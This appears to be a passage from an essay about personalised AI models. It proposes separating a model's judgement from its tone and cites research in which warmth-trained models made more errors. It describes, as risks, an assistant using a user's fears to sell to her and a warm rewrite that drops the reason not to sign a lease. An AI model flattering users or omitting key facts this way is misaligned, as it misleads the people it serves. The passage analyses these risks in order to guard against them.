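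A better limit would restrict what the assistant may use a fact for. Gebreegziabher and colleagues draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that privacy depends on whether information is used in ways that fit the context in which someone shared it. By that standard, an assistant could use the baker's remark that she fears criticism to decide how to word a review, but not to decide whether to mention the customer numbers or try to sell her something. A dashboard like the one described earlier could let her see and correct such facts, but she would still need some assurance about how the assistant used them.

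Developers could enforce such a limit by separating the judgement from the wording. The assistant could first assess the plan using the facts that bear on the business, such as her working hours, without seeing that she is proud or afraid. A second step could then use her personality to choose the tone. The warmth experiment gives some reason to think this could work. GPT-4o rewrote thousands of replies in a warmer style under instructions to preserve their content, and the researchers found the sample they checked acceptable. The errors appeared when the newly trained models had to produce the answer and the warmth together.

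Ibrahim and colleagues did not test this design. It would need another check at the end, because a rewrite could turn "this street has half the customers you need" into "you may want to look at footfall", which is not false but leaves out the reason not to sign the lease.
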